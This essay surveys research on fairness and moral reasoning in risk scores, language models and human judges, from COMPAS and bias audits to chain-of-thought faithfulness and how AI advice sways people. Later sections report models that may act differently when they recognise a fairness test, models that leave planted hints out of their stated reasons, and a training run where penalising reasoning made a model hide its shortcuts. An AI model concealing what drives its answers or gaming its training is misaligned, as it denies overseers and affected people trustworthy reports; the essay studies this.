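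*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for probabilities. It considers three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in every group, and so do people who don't reoffend. Scores can meet all three only if predictions are perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can come close only if one of those is nearly true. The proof applies however the scores are produced, so a magistrate or a language model faces the same conflict as COMPAS.

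Judges aren't neutral either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite several experiments in which judges showed bias against people outside their own group. In Virginia, when judges departed from a risk tool's sentencing advice, Black offenders tended to get longer sentences, whereas most other personal characteristics that predicted a departure were associated with leniency. In the simulation of New York bail decisions, releasing people in order of predicted risk could reduce both crime and racial disparities. A court that dropped a risk score because of its unequal error rates might therefore end up with larger disparities.

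### Which mistakes should be equal

A judge can use Northpointe's measure to see how well a label predicts whether someone will reoffend. ProPublica's measure shows defendants who won't reoffend how likely the court is to think they will. ProPublica made this point in its response to Northpointe, arguing that the test looks very different to people it wrongly classifies as future criminals.

Taking the defendant's side means equalising false positive rates, which usually requires different cut-offs for different groups. Reyes, the magistrate who detains anyone with a risk above 0.25, might have to raise the cut-off to 0.35 for Black defendants only. A Black defendant and a white defendant who both had a risk of 0.30 would then get different rulings because of their race. Some people would call this discrimination, while others might defend it as a correction for unequal policing, since the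 base rates count arrests, and police may arrest Black people more often for the same conduct. Better data on policing would help to show how much of the gap in base rates reflects a real difference in conduct, but would not settle how courts should respond to it.

The choice of fairness measure also depends on what happens to people after they are scored. Chouldechova notes that some risk scores are used to direct help, such as closer support after release. There, a false positive gives someone support they didn't need and a false negative leaves someone without support they did need, so the group with more false negatives has the stronger complaint. She calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The proof supports this, since it shows which measures conflict but not which one to prefer.

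### One patient with many backgrounds

Experiments that change only a person's background can show whether a decision maker responded to race, which unequal error rates can't do because the groups may differ in many other ways. Mahmud Omar and colleagues published one such experiment in Nature Medicine in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations.

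Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that language models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments when the case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ patients, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as the symptoms justified. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes, and often recommended basic tests or none for those with low or middle incomes.

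More care can be worse for a patient, because unnecessary invasive procedures can cause injury. A few of the labels could also be medically relevant. For example, a homeless patient may have nowhere to recover, which is a reason to keep them in hospital. But a patient's income doesn't affect whether a head injury needs a scan.

In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 100 invented cases of stomach and bowel complaints. The clearest differences were again in mental health referrals. The odds of a referral were 1.63 times as high for homeless Black patients as for patients with no stated background, and 1.49 times as high for patients with low incomes. If a model referred 20% of patients with no stated background, it would refer about 29% of homeless Black patients at those odds.

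Tests published in 2026 found less bias. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool soon after its launch in January. The tool recommended care that wasn't urgent enough for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. The data are compatible with anything from 8 points in Black patients' favour to 14 points against them, so this is weak evidence of equal treatment. In one diabetic emergency, the tool underestimated the urgency in four of the eight versions with a Black patient and one of the eight with a white patient. Chance could explain this difference, since five mistakes falling at random among 16 versions would split at least this unevenly more than a quarter of the time. Remarks from family or friends that played down the symptoms had a clearer effect, raising the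 share of borderline cases with a shifted recommendation from 3.3% to 13.3%.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reports a much larger test. Young and Matthews gave 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, identical cases of patients in pain, varying only race and sex. Some versions stated the patient's race and sex, and others gave only a name. After they corrected for the number of tests, none of the 1,386 comparisons showed a reliable difference. When they corrected within each model separately, a few differences remained, and these favoured Black patients. They could rule out a difference in pain ratings of more than one point on a ten-point scale. Their evidence on strong painkillers was less precise, and in a related experiment with four open models they couldn't rule out gaps of about 20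 percentage points.

The differences between models were far larger than those between patient groups. The same white male patient got the high opioid dose in 6% of responses under one model's configuration and 93% under another's. Some of this spread may come from differences in software and prompt format, but the hospital's choice of system would still matter more to a patient in pain than how that system responded to their race.

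### Doctors and nurses

Doctors haven't always done so well. In an emergency-department study that Young and Matthews summarise, men and women reported similar pain, but 67% of men got some pain relief compared with 60% of women, and 56% of men got an opioid compared with 45% of women. These were real patients, so their cases may have differed in other ways. An experiment by Hoffman and colleagues is closer to the tests on models. Half of the white medical students and junior doctors believed untrue claims about how Black and white bodies differ, and these participants gave a Black patient lower pain ratings. In another experiment, which used simulated patients with back pain, the female clinicians rated antidepressants and mental health referral higher for female patients than for male patients. Omar and colleagues found a similar pattern in models.

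*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compares nurses with ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3 on 1,505 children's cases. Each was about as accurate for girls as for boys, at roughly 53% for nurses, 76% for ChatGPT 4o and 47% for Grok 3. Nurses' accuracy varied more by age. They triaged only 40% of children under two correctly, compared with 53–57% of older children, while ChatGPT 4o triaged 77% of the youngest group correctly. The children in each group had different illnesses, so the youngest may simply have been harder for the nurses to assess. ChatGPT 4o was more accurate than the nurses for every group, which a check of fairness alone would not show.

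### Names on applications

In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported sending employers résumés that were identical except for the names. Applicants with white-sounding names got more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Researchers have since used the same method on language models, with conflicting results. In 2023 Tamkin and colleagues found that a model favoured women and minorities, while several papers in 2024 reported penalties for minority applicants.

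Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, repeated the test on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5, using job applications, credit files and emergency cases that differed only in the name. Each model rated the applications one at a time, made yes/no decisions, and ranked candidates in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference by race or sex. In hiring, the models shortlisted about 56% of applicants, and the gap between Black- and white-sounding names was 0.2 percentage points. Being listed first had at least as much effect on a candidate's rank as any demographic difference.

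A model might treat groups equally because it recognises that it is being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models four identical applications under different names and later asked what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. To disguise the test, the researchers also put the names on applications of varying quality. The models almost never described these requests as tests of fairness or bias unless the question suggested it. The researchers still found no reliable difference between groups, although the rankings for credit and emergency cases were too imprecise to rule out a small penalty.

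*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, did find a difference by sex. Rozado asked 20 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, to choose between a man and a woman in 12 situations where being chosen was good for the person, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place. The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time. When being chosen was bad for the person, as in layoffs and evictions, they chose the man 51.3% of the time. Differences by ethnicity were tiny.

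Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the man's and woman's labels swapped, so a model that judged only the documents would choose women exactly half the time. For women to be chosen 56.4% of the time, the woman must have been chosen with both documents in at least 12.8% of pairs, or more than one in eight. In those pairs, the label outweighed the document or, in close cases, chance decided the choice, though Rozado calls the effect small.

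Rozado's results may differ from Vohra and Ravikiran's partly because Rozado's models had to choose one person, while theirs could declare a tie. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested the effect of this difference on nine open models. When the models had to choose between two résumés, they mostly picked whichever came first, and the results seemed to show severe ethnic discrimination. When ties were allowed, most models declared one in at least 94% of comparisons, and the apparent discrimination disappeared. Order can't explain Rozado's result, because swapping the labels put women first as often as men. But a forced choice can turn a very slight preference into a decision, and employers with one job to fill have to make that kind of choice.

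Current language models seem to respond less to an applicant's name than the employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study did. The comparison is imperfect because those employers believed the applicants were real, whereas nobody gets or loses a job in a test of a language model.

### When the group has to be inferred

Models can easily notice a name or a stated race, and training may have taught them to be careful with it. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) tested this by giving 14 models 100 everyday dilemmas. One version stated the sex and ethnicity of the people involved, while another required the model to work them out from a logic puzzle. With the hardest puzzles, the share of decisions that turned against the person concerned rose by 4.4 percentage points, even though nearly all the models solved more than 93% of those puzzles.

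Shafiei and colleagues describe this as fairness that depends on seeing the label. A less worrying reading is possible, because men and white people also fared worse in the puzzle version. The labels seem to have led the models to treat nearly everyone more favourably, and losing that benefit isn't the same as favouring one group over another. Solving a hard puzzle first could also have affected the decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash changed only modestly, and GPT-4o moved in the opposite direction.

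Dialect is a more realistic hidden cue, and the evidence on it is worse for the models. Young and Matthews cite research from 2024 in which language models made covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect alone. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that their own results may not extend to dialect or photographs. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) helps explain why. Models vary widely in how often they infer that someone is Black from different cues. With no cue at all, Llama 3.1 assumed that nearly every user was white, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown". A court that tested a model with names would therefore know little about how the model handles a witness statement written in dialect.

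### Hiding the information

The obvious remedy is masking, or removing race, sex and similar facts before the decision maker sees the case. It works best when the decision maker responds directly to those facts. When Rozado removed the line stating each candidate's sex but left the names, the share of women chosen fell from 56.4% to 54.1%, about a third of the way to an even split. Removing the ethnicity line eliminated the small difference by ethnicity. Instructions to ignore such facts are less dependable. Their effects varied widely across the three models in the reoffending study by Mallari and colleagues, and UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that prompting reduced GPT-4o's bias in only 67% of cases in the Omar study.

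Masking can't equalise error rates, though. Risk tools such as COMPAS already leave out race, yet COMPAS's false positive rate was still about twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Other facts can also act as proxies for race. For example, Black defendants in US records tend to be younger, so a score that counts youth as a risk factor will tend to rate them as higher risk.

It is also hard to hide someone's background in ordinary prose. Chen and Xiao gave their nine models résumés with no names and identical language skills, so the only clues to ethnicity were in a section on interests and community work. The models identified the applicant's ethnic background 76% of the time overall, and every time when the clues were obvious. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) reports that sex was still easy to recover from anonymised German résumés written by language models,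 even after the researchers had replaced gendered wording, but ethnicity was not easy to recover. Models that can infer a person's background don't necessarily use it in their judgements. When Chen and Xiao's models scored the résumés one at a time, the common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

Sometimes masking makes decisions worse. ProPublica found that 61.2% of men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. Holt, the magistrate who detains anyone with a risk above 0.5, would detain both the men and the women if the label were the only information available, although the women's rate is below 50%. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County didn't use. Whether a court should use sex in this way is another moral choice, because doing so treats two people with the same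 record differently. The case for using sex is often stronger in medicine, because sex and age can change which diagnosis is likely.

An office can hide group membership from the person or model making a decision and still keep it in a separate file. Once the outcomes are known, the office can use that file to compare mistakes across groups. ProPublica, for example, couldn't have calculated false positive rates by race without a record of each defendant's race.

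## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An office with thousands of past cases can compare its mistakes across racial groups, but a single defendant who suspects that race affected a ruling has little evidence except the reasons the judge gave. The defendant can challenge a bad reason on appeal. Reasons also help a court or hospital correct its mistakes, and help everyone else predict how it will decide a new kind of case.

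An appeal court mostly checks whether the stated reasons are true and whether the law allows them. It can do this even if the judge decided on a hunch and found the reasons afterwards. Correcting or predicting verdicts requires a faithful explanation, one that names what actually caused the verdict. Suppose a model ranks a patient low for a transplant because of their postcode but writes that their heart is too weak. Doctors who want to fix the mistake will recheck the heart and overlook the postcode.

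### Moral performance and moral competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, Nature, February 2026) makes a related distinction between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers by whatever means, and moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site that interviewed the co-author Joshua May, quotes the paper's practical argument that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale.

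Haas and colleagues name three obstacles to testing for competence, one of which is that a model may be imitating moral reasoning it has already read. Models have been trained on most of the published test questions and the commentary on them, so the researchers want new questions designed to detect when a model is guessing what people want to hear.

Another obstacle, moral multidimensionality, is that which facts are relevant depends on the context. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine when planning a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. The proposed test varies many such details within the same scenario, some relevant and some not, and records which ones change the model's answer. Testers should also vary the wording and format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

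The last obstacle is pluralism. Moral standards vary between cultures and areas of life, and clever question design can't solve that problem. Haas and colleagues suggest a global effort to write tests for particular cultures.

The swapping test works only if it changes both relevant and irrelevant details. A model that never changes its answer would pass a test that changed only irrelevant details, as would a model that changes its answer after every edit if the test changed only relevant ones. GPT-4o mini missed a relevant change in the example of the wrongfully and rightfully convicted prisoners, while the models that judged the Reddit posts often changed their answers when only the narration changed. Passing the swapping test would be better evidence of competence than passing the transitivity test.

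May doesn't think current models are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. A sceptic could reply that every proposed test measures only behaviour, so a model that passed them all might still understand nothing. That may not matter much to a court, which needs to know that the model's verdict depends on the right facts, including in cases unlike the ones it tested. The court can find that out without settling what understanding is.

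### Finding the facts that matter

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) splits moral competence into five abilities: spotting the morally relevant facts, weighing them, saying why they matter, combining them into a verdict, and noticing what information is missing. Six models and 22 lay people answered questions on all five for 12 published scenarios. In one scenario, a doctor has enough medicine for either a young child or an elderly patient. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. No model did worse than the lay people on any ability, and GPT-4o did better on four.

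Like the kidney pairs, the published scenarios contained little that was irrelevant. For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues used 12 unpublished scenarios, removed morally loaded words and deliberately included irrelevant details. They report each result as a coefficient β, which gives the probability that an assessor prefers the model's answer to the lay person's:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β)).

The table applies this formula to their results for spotting the relevant facts. A dash means they found no reliable difference from lay people.

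| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

The percentages are all fairly close to 50%, though Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal. The clearest change is in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also became worse than lay people at weighing the facts. In the second experiment, all six models were still about as good as lay people at giving reasons and reaching a conclusion.

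The models may have done worse on the new scenarios because these included irrelevant details, or because the models could no longer draw on published discussions. The comparison also favours people, since the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each scenario but used each model's first. The assessors didn't prefer professional philosophers' answers to lay people's, perhaps because philosophers are no better at this or because lay assessors can't tell which answers are better. All six models are now old. Still, a parole file is much more like the new scenarios than the original ones.

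### Marking the reasoning

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) scores a model's reasoning regardless of its verdict. For 1,000 dilemmas, 53 people with training in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria describing what good reasoning should include or avoid, and a second expert reviewed the criteria for each dilemma. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). Another language model, GPT-oss-120b, checks the reasoning against each criterion.

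In the published results, which cover 14 models and half of the dilemmas, the models met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice. This is the easiest part, because a model can often do it by leaving something out. The models met 54% of the criteria about clarity, 53% of those about identifying relevant considerations, 50% of those about helpfulness and only 48% of those about weighing considerations against one another. Qwen3 235B did best on the weighing criteria, meeting 65% of them, while GPT-5 met 52% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 27%.

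The comparison between companies is less secure. Chiu and colleagues marked the models' intermediate reasoning, but companies such as Google and OpenAI tend to release only a summary of it, which may omit points made in the full version. Low marks don't necessarily mean poor reasoning, either. Careful answers of about 500 words written by experts averaged only 0.53 out of 1. Equally careful answers arguing for the opposite verdict averaged 0.55, which is good evidence that the criteria don't favour one side.

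In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) repeated the test with newer models and marked their final answers. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73, Gemini 3.1 Pro 72 and GPT-5.4 70 out of 100. Zhu and Lazar think such scores underrate the models, because the philosophers had written lists of criteria while the models had written essays. When they asked models to write lists too, GPT-5.4's covered 88% of the philosophers' points and Claude Opus 4.6's covered 89%.

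Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of *MoReBench*'s criteria are too specific. Under the benchmark's instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. Zhu and Lazar had 44% of the criteria rewritten to meet that standard, and the average score across 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

That increase is hard to interpret. GPT-5.4 proposed the rewrites and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, although both were among the models being tested. More general criteria are also easier to meet. After the rewrites, the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, almost the same as GPT-5.4's 89.9. Either small models can already identify most of the considerations philosophers would mention, as Zhu and Lazar believe, or the test has become too easy to distinguish good reasoning from mediocre reasoning. They acknowledge that their results don't settle whether the models reach their verdicts for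 the right reasons, since a model could list 20 sound considerations and base its verdict on something it never mentions.

### Hints that the model doesn't mention

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones by planting a reason in the prompt. Suppose a model answers B to an exam question. The researchers ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, and the model switches to C. If the model doesn't mention the professor in its written reasoning, it has left out something that changed its answer.

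In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints in only 25% of the cases where they had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Among the 10,276 answers that a hint had changed, the acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, models acknowledged it about 54% of the time.

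These models write out their thinking before answering, and a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that answers are shorter and leave out many things. In either case, a defendant who sees only the answer may not learn that the hint influenced it. The exact figures also depend on how the cases are classified, since three methods applied to the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

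Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful, since no short text can list everything that affected an answer. They took cases in which three small models hadn't mentioned the hint and replaced the written reasoning with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the reasoning had influenced those answers even though it left out the hint.

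They also asked repeatedly, and found that one model, Gemma 3 4B, had close to a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts. That is less reassuring than it sounds. If a model mentions the hint with probability q each time, the chance of at least one mention in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

If each explanation has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint (q = 0.1), the chance that at least one of 16 explanations (k = 16) mentions it is about 81%. A defendant, however, normally gets one explanation. For the other two models, the chance of at least one mention stayed below 50%. When hints were hidden in formatting, extra attempts made little difference for any of the three models.

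Zaman and Srivastava are right that failing to mention a hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning worthless. For an appeal, though, the most important thing to include is whatever changed the decision, and these explanations left it out.

Models' stated reasons can also be unfaithful without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models asked separately "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" sometimes answered "yes" to both, or "no" to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate reached 13% for one model in public use but was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. These were factual questions. Huang found much larger yes/no effects on moral dilemmas, which suggests that the problem could be worse where the answer is a close call. In parole cases, Laqueur and Copus found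 GPT-5's justifications unreliable even though its predictions were good.

### Penalising the admission

A model takes a shortcut when it earns a high mark without properly doing the task. One response to a model that writes "I'll take a shortcut here" is to penalise it in training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened when Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning as well, in a small training run that wasn't part of any released model.

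According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, unmentioned ones became about four times as common (0.364 × 1.26 / 0.112 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the penalty didn't take the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

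The run involved shortcuts rather than moral verdicts, but a developer who wanted a fairer bail model could easily make the same mistake. Penalising every mention of a defendant's race might teach the model to keep using race without mentioning it, and anyone who then read its explanations would think it had stopped.

### People who defend answers they never gave

In 2012 the Swedish researchers Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a paper survey of moral opinions. One statement was that governments should be forbidden from monitoring email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. After people had marked their answers, the researchers used a trick with glued paper to reverse the meaning of two statements, so someone who had opposed the monitoring now seemed to have supported it. They then asked participants to explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent missed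 at least one of the two reversals, and about half argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once.

Critics point out that people rarely expect a survey to change after they have answered it, and some may have assumed the mistake was their own and gone along with it. People may also notice more when they take more care. In an earlier version of the experiment, participants explained why they had preferred a photograph they had actually rejected, and they noticed the swap only about a fifth of the time. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated it in 2013 with an interviewer who helped some participants recall how they had chosen. Those participants noticed the swap 80% of the time. A judge who spends days writing a ruling is perhaps more like them than like someone filling in a survey.

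The survey shows that people can give sincere reasons for a verdict they never reached. It doesn't show how often they misstate their reasons for verdicts they did reach, which is what the hint experiments measure in models. The war-crimes appeal is a closer comparison. The defendant's character seemed to sway the judges, as a planted hint would, but none of them mentioned it in their written reasons. Nobody can tell which judges it influenced, but given this evidence, it would be unwise to assume that judges name such influences more often than language models do.

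### Scores that anyone can recalculate

The formula of a simple predictive model is a full explanation of its scores. Suppose a tool gives 2 points for being under 23, 1 for a pending charge and 1 for a missed court date, and labels anyone with 4 points high risk. A 21-year-old with a pending charge and a missed date scores 4. His lawyer can see that he would have scored 3 without the charge, and can focus on correcting the record if the charge is wrong. The Public Safety Assessment works roughly this way.

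The owner of a proprietary tool such as COMPAS keeps its formula secret. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler has described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. The parole board turned him down after he received a high COMPAS score. He found a mistake in one of the answers used to calculate the score, but he couldn't show that correcting it would have made a difference because he didn't know how much weight that answer carried.

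The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models people can read, not unreadable models with explanations attached. Her case is strong for reoffending scores, because an equation with two variables was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, so keeping the model secret adds little accuracy. Her argument is harder to apply to a parole transcript, which no points system can process. Even a public formula shows only how the score was calculated, not why the cut-off was set at 4 points.

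### Changing the facts to check the reason

Anyone with access to a language model can run a case again with a fact removed, although nobody can recalculate the model's verdict by hand. Suppose a model recommends detaining a man and cites a missed court date and a pending charge. His lawyer suspects the real reason is the man's address. The table shows what the model would do under three possible explanations for its recommendation.

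| Facts left in the file | Either stated reason is enough | Both stated reasons are needed | The address decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stated reasons | Detain | Detain | Detain |
| Only the pending charge | Detain | Release | Detain |
| Only the missed date | Detain | Release | Detain |
| Neither | Release | Release | Detain |

Removing one reason at a time can't distinguish the first explanation from the last, so the lawyer has to remove both reasons together. If the model still recommends detention, the lawyer can put them back and change the address. The lawyer needs to run each version of the case several times, because some verdicts change by chance, and to use the same model version and instructions as the court.

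The same method works on a secret formula if its owner allows outsiders to run it. Rodríguez could have learned what he needed if his score had been recalculated with the answer corrected.

A judge can't decide the same case again without remembering the first time. Researchers can look for patterns across many rulings, as they did with the Harris County magistrates, but a pattern doesn't show why a judge made a particular decision. An appeal court reviewing that decision can check only whether the stated reasons are sound. In a close case there are often sound reasons for both detention and release, so a judge swayed by sympathy or prejudice can still write a ruling that the appeal court will uphold.

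## How machine advice changes the person who decides

A judge's written ruling can omit the influence of a machine's advice, just as it can omit the influence of prejudice. Most proposals for using AI in courts and hospitals keep a person in charge, in the hope that they will catch the machine's mistakes. In a seminar talk, Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023) called this human in the loop "a placebo rather than a panacea". Researchers have to study the person and the machine together to test whether this criticism is fair.

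Suppose a judge and a risk tool are each right in 65% of yes-or-no cases and disagree in 36% of them. In every disagreement exactly one of them is right, so both are right in 65 − 18 = 47% of cases. If the judge sees the tool's answer and settles a share s of the disagreements correctly, the accuracy of the pair is

0.47 + 0.36 × s.

If a judge and a tool are each right 65% of the time, a judge who always or never follows the tool settles half of their disagreements correctly and is still right 65% of the time. Settling 70% of the disagreements correctly would raise the judge's accuracy to 72%. So a tool that is only as accurate as the judge helps only if the judge can often tell when the tool is wrong.

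### Bail decisions with and without a score

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that compared a judge's decisions with and without algorithmic advice. They analysed 1,891 first arrests in which the judge either released the person without a deposit or required cash bail. In cases chosen at random, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a points score based on nine factors, and its recommendation for the case. The researchers counted two kinds of mistake: requiring cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested for a new crime if released, and releasing someone who was then arrested for a new crime.

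The selective-labels problem arises here too, but randomisation avoids it. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants, of whom the same unknown number N would stay out of trouble if released. The judge releases 560 of them without the score and 540 with it. That leaves N − 560 needless bail orders without the score and N − 540 with it, so the score adds 20, whatever N is.

In the real trial, when the judge hadn't seen the score's recommendations, their decisions differed from those recommendations in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendations raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points but didn't significantly change the rate of mistakes. The judge often overruled the score, but didn't reliably do so in the right cases.

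The researchers also asked what would have happened if bail decisions had followed the score alone. They couldn't calculate this exactly because the data don't show what would have happened if defendants had been released in cases where the score recommended release but the judge required bail. They instead calculated the best and worst results compatible with the data. Even in the best case, following the score alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did. There was no clear difference in the number of harmful releases.

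Which of the two is better depends on how bad each mistake is. The judge alone was clearly better for anyone who thinks a needless bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as a harmful release. At lower ratios, the data don't show which is better, either for Reyes, who counts a harmful release as three times as bad as a needless bail order, or for Holt, who counts the two mistakes as equal. The score was not clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

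This result seems to conflict with the simulation of New York bail decisions, in which following a ranking by risk could have cut crime substantially, but that simulation used a more complex model and kept the number of people in jail the same. In Dane County, a separate formula turned the scores into a recommendation, and its cut-offs may have been too strict even if the scores ranked people well. If so, the county could loosen them without a better predictive model.

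Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It was also harsher than the judge and made many more needless bail orders. They used one prompt and one old model, so the result is weak evidence about current models. The trial data were also interim, covering about 40% of enrolled cases, and the researchers present the results as an illustration of their method. Even so, the study is rare evidence from real decisions, and it shows that a court can't assume a score will improve a judge's rulings.

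### Advice that people like

A language model can produce arguments for its answer, whereas a bail score gives a judge a number and a recommendation. People tend to rate those arguments highly. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 US adults rated moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people without knowing which was which. According to a summary in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), participants rated GPT-4's reasoning above that of undergraduate philosophy students, including on intelligence and trustworthiness. The same paper summarises research by Dillion and colleagues in which people preferred GPT-4o's moral advice to that of a representative sample of Americans and to that of The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column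 by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah.

Meincke and colleagues ran their own comparison with The Ethicist. They took 20 dilemmas that the column had published after GPT-4's release, so the answers couldn't have been in its training data, and gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a guide to style. The raters were 100 online participants, 69 business students and an expert panel of academics and clergy. Their ratings of how useful each piece of advice was showed no clear difference between GPT-4 and Appiah. When they chose between the two, they picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The online participants accounted for most of this preference. The experts chose GPT-4 55.5% of the time and the students 51.3%, both close enough to 50% to be due to chance.

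The main experiment tested whether 642 new participants, split into three groups, would want such advice. The first group read only the dilemmas and preferred an AI adviser in 27.4% of them. The second read both pieces of advice with their sources and chose the AI's in 46.8%. The third read the same advice without the sources and chose the AI's in 53.7%. The first two results may differ partly because the first group said whom they would like to ask, while the others said which advice was more useful. The last two groups answered the same question, so the gap of about seven points between them is a fair measure of the bias against AI.

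Garcia, Qian (of Google DeepMind) and Palminteri (2024) found a similar bias in *The Moral Turing Test*. They collected answers to 60 scenarios from people and two GPT-3.5 models, then asked 230 raters to guess the source of each answer and say whether they agreed with it. The raters identified the source with moderate accuracy. They preferred the models' justifications in personal moral dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five others, and people's in everyday choices with no moral content. But they agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, even after the researchers had disguised the models' text by shortening it and adding typos.

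That pattern alone doesn't prove bias, because people may guess that a machine wrote an answer because they dislike it. *Me vs. the machine?* avoids this problem by assigning the label at random. All participants read advice from ChatGPT, but some believed that another online worker had written it. Those who knew the source rated the same advice as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic.

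These results show whether raters found the advice useful or agreed with it, not whether it was right, and nobody had an independent standard to judge it against. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* reports that Appiah himself attributed GPT-4's success to its persuasiveness and to a "cultural average" picked up in training. If he is right, the model did well because its advice was close to what most readers already thought, and such advice would be just as popular on a question where most readers were wrong.

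### Advice that people follow

People who say they distrust a machine's moral advice may still follow it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) provide early evidence in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it in several wordings whether sacrificing one person to save five is right, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then showed each participant one of six such answers before asking about a trolley dilemma.

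Participants shifted their verdicts towards whichever answer they had read. In the dilemma about whether to push a stranger off a bridge, the advice even reversed the majority verdict. The advice had almost the same effect whether participants knew it came from ChatGPT or thought it came from a human moral adviser. Yet 80% said they would have given the same verdict without the advice.

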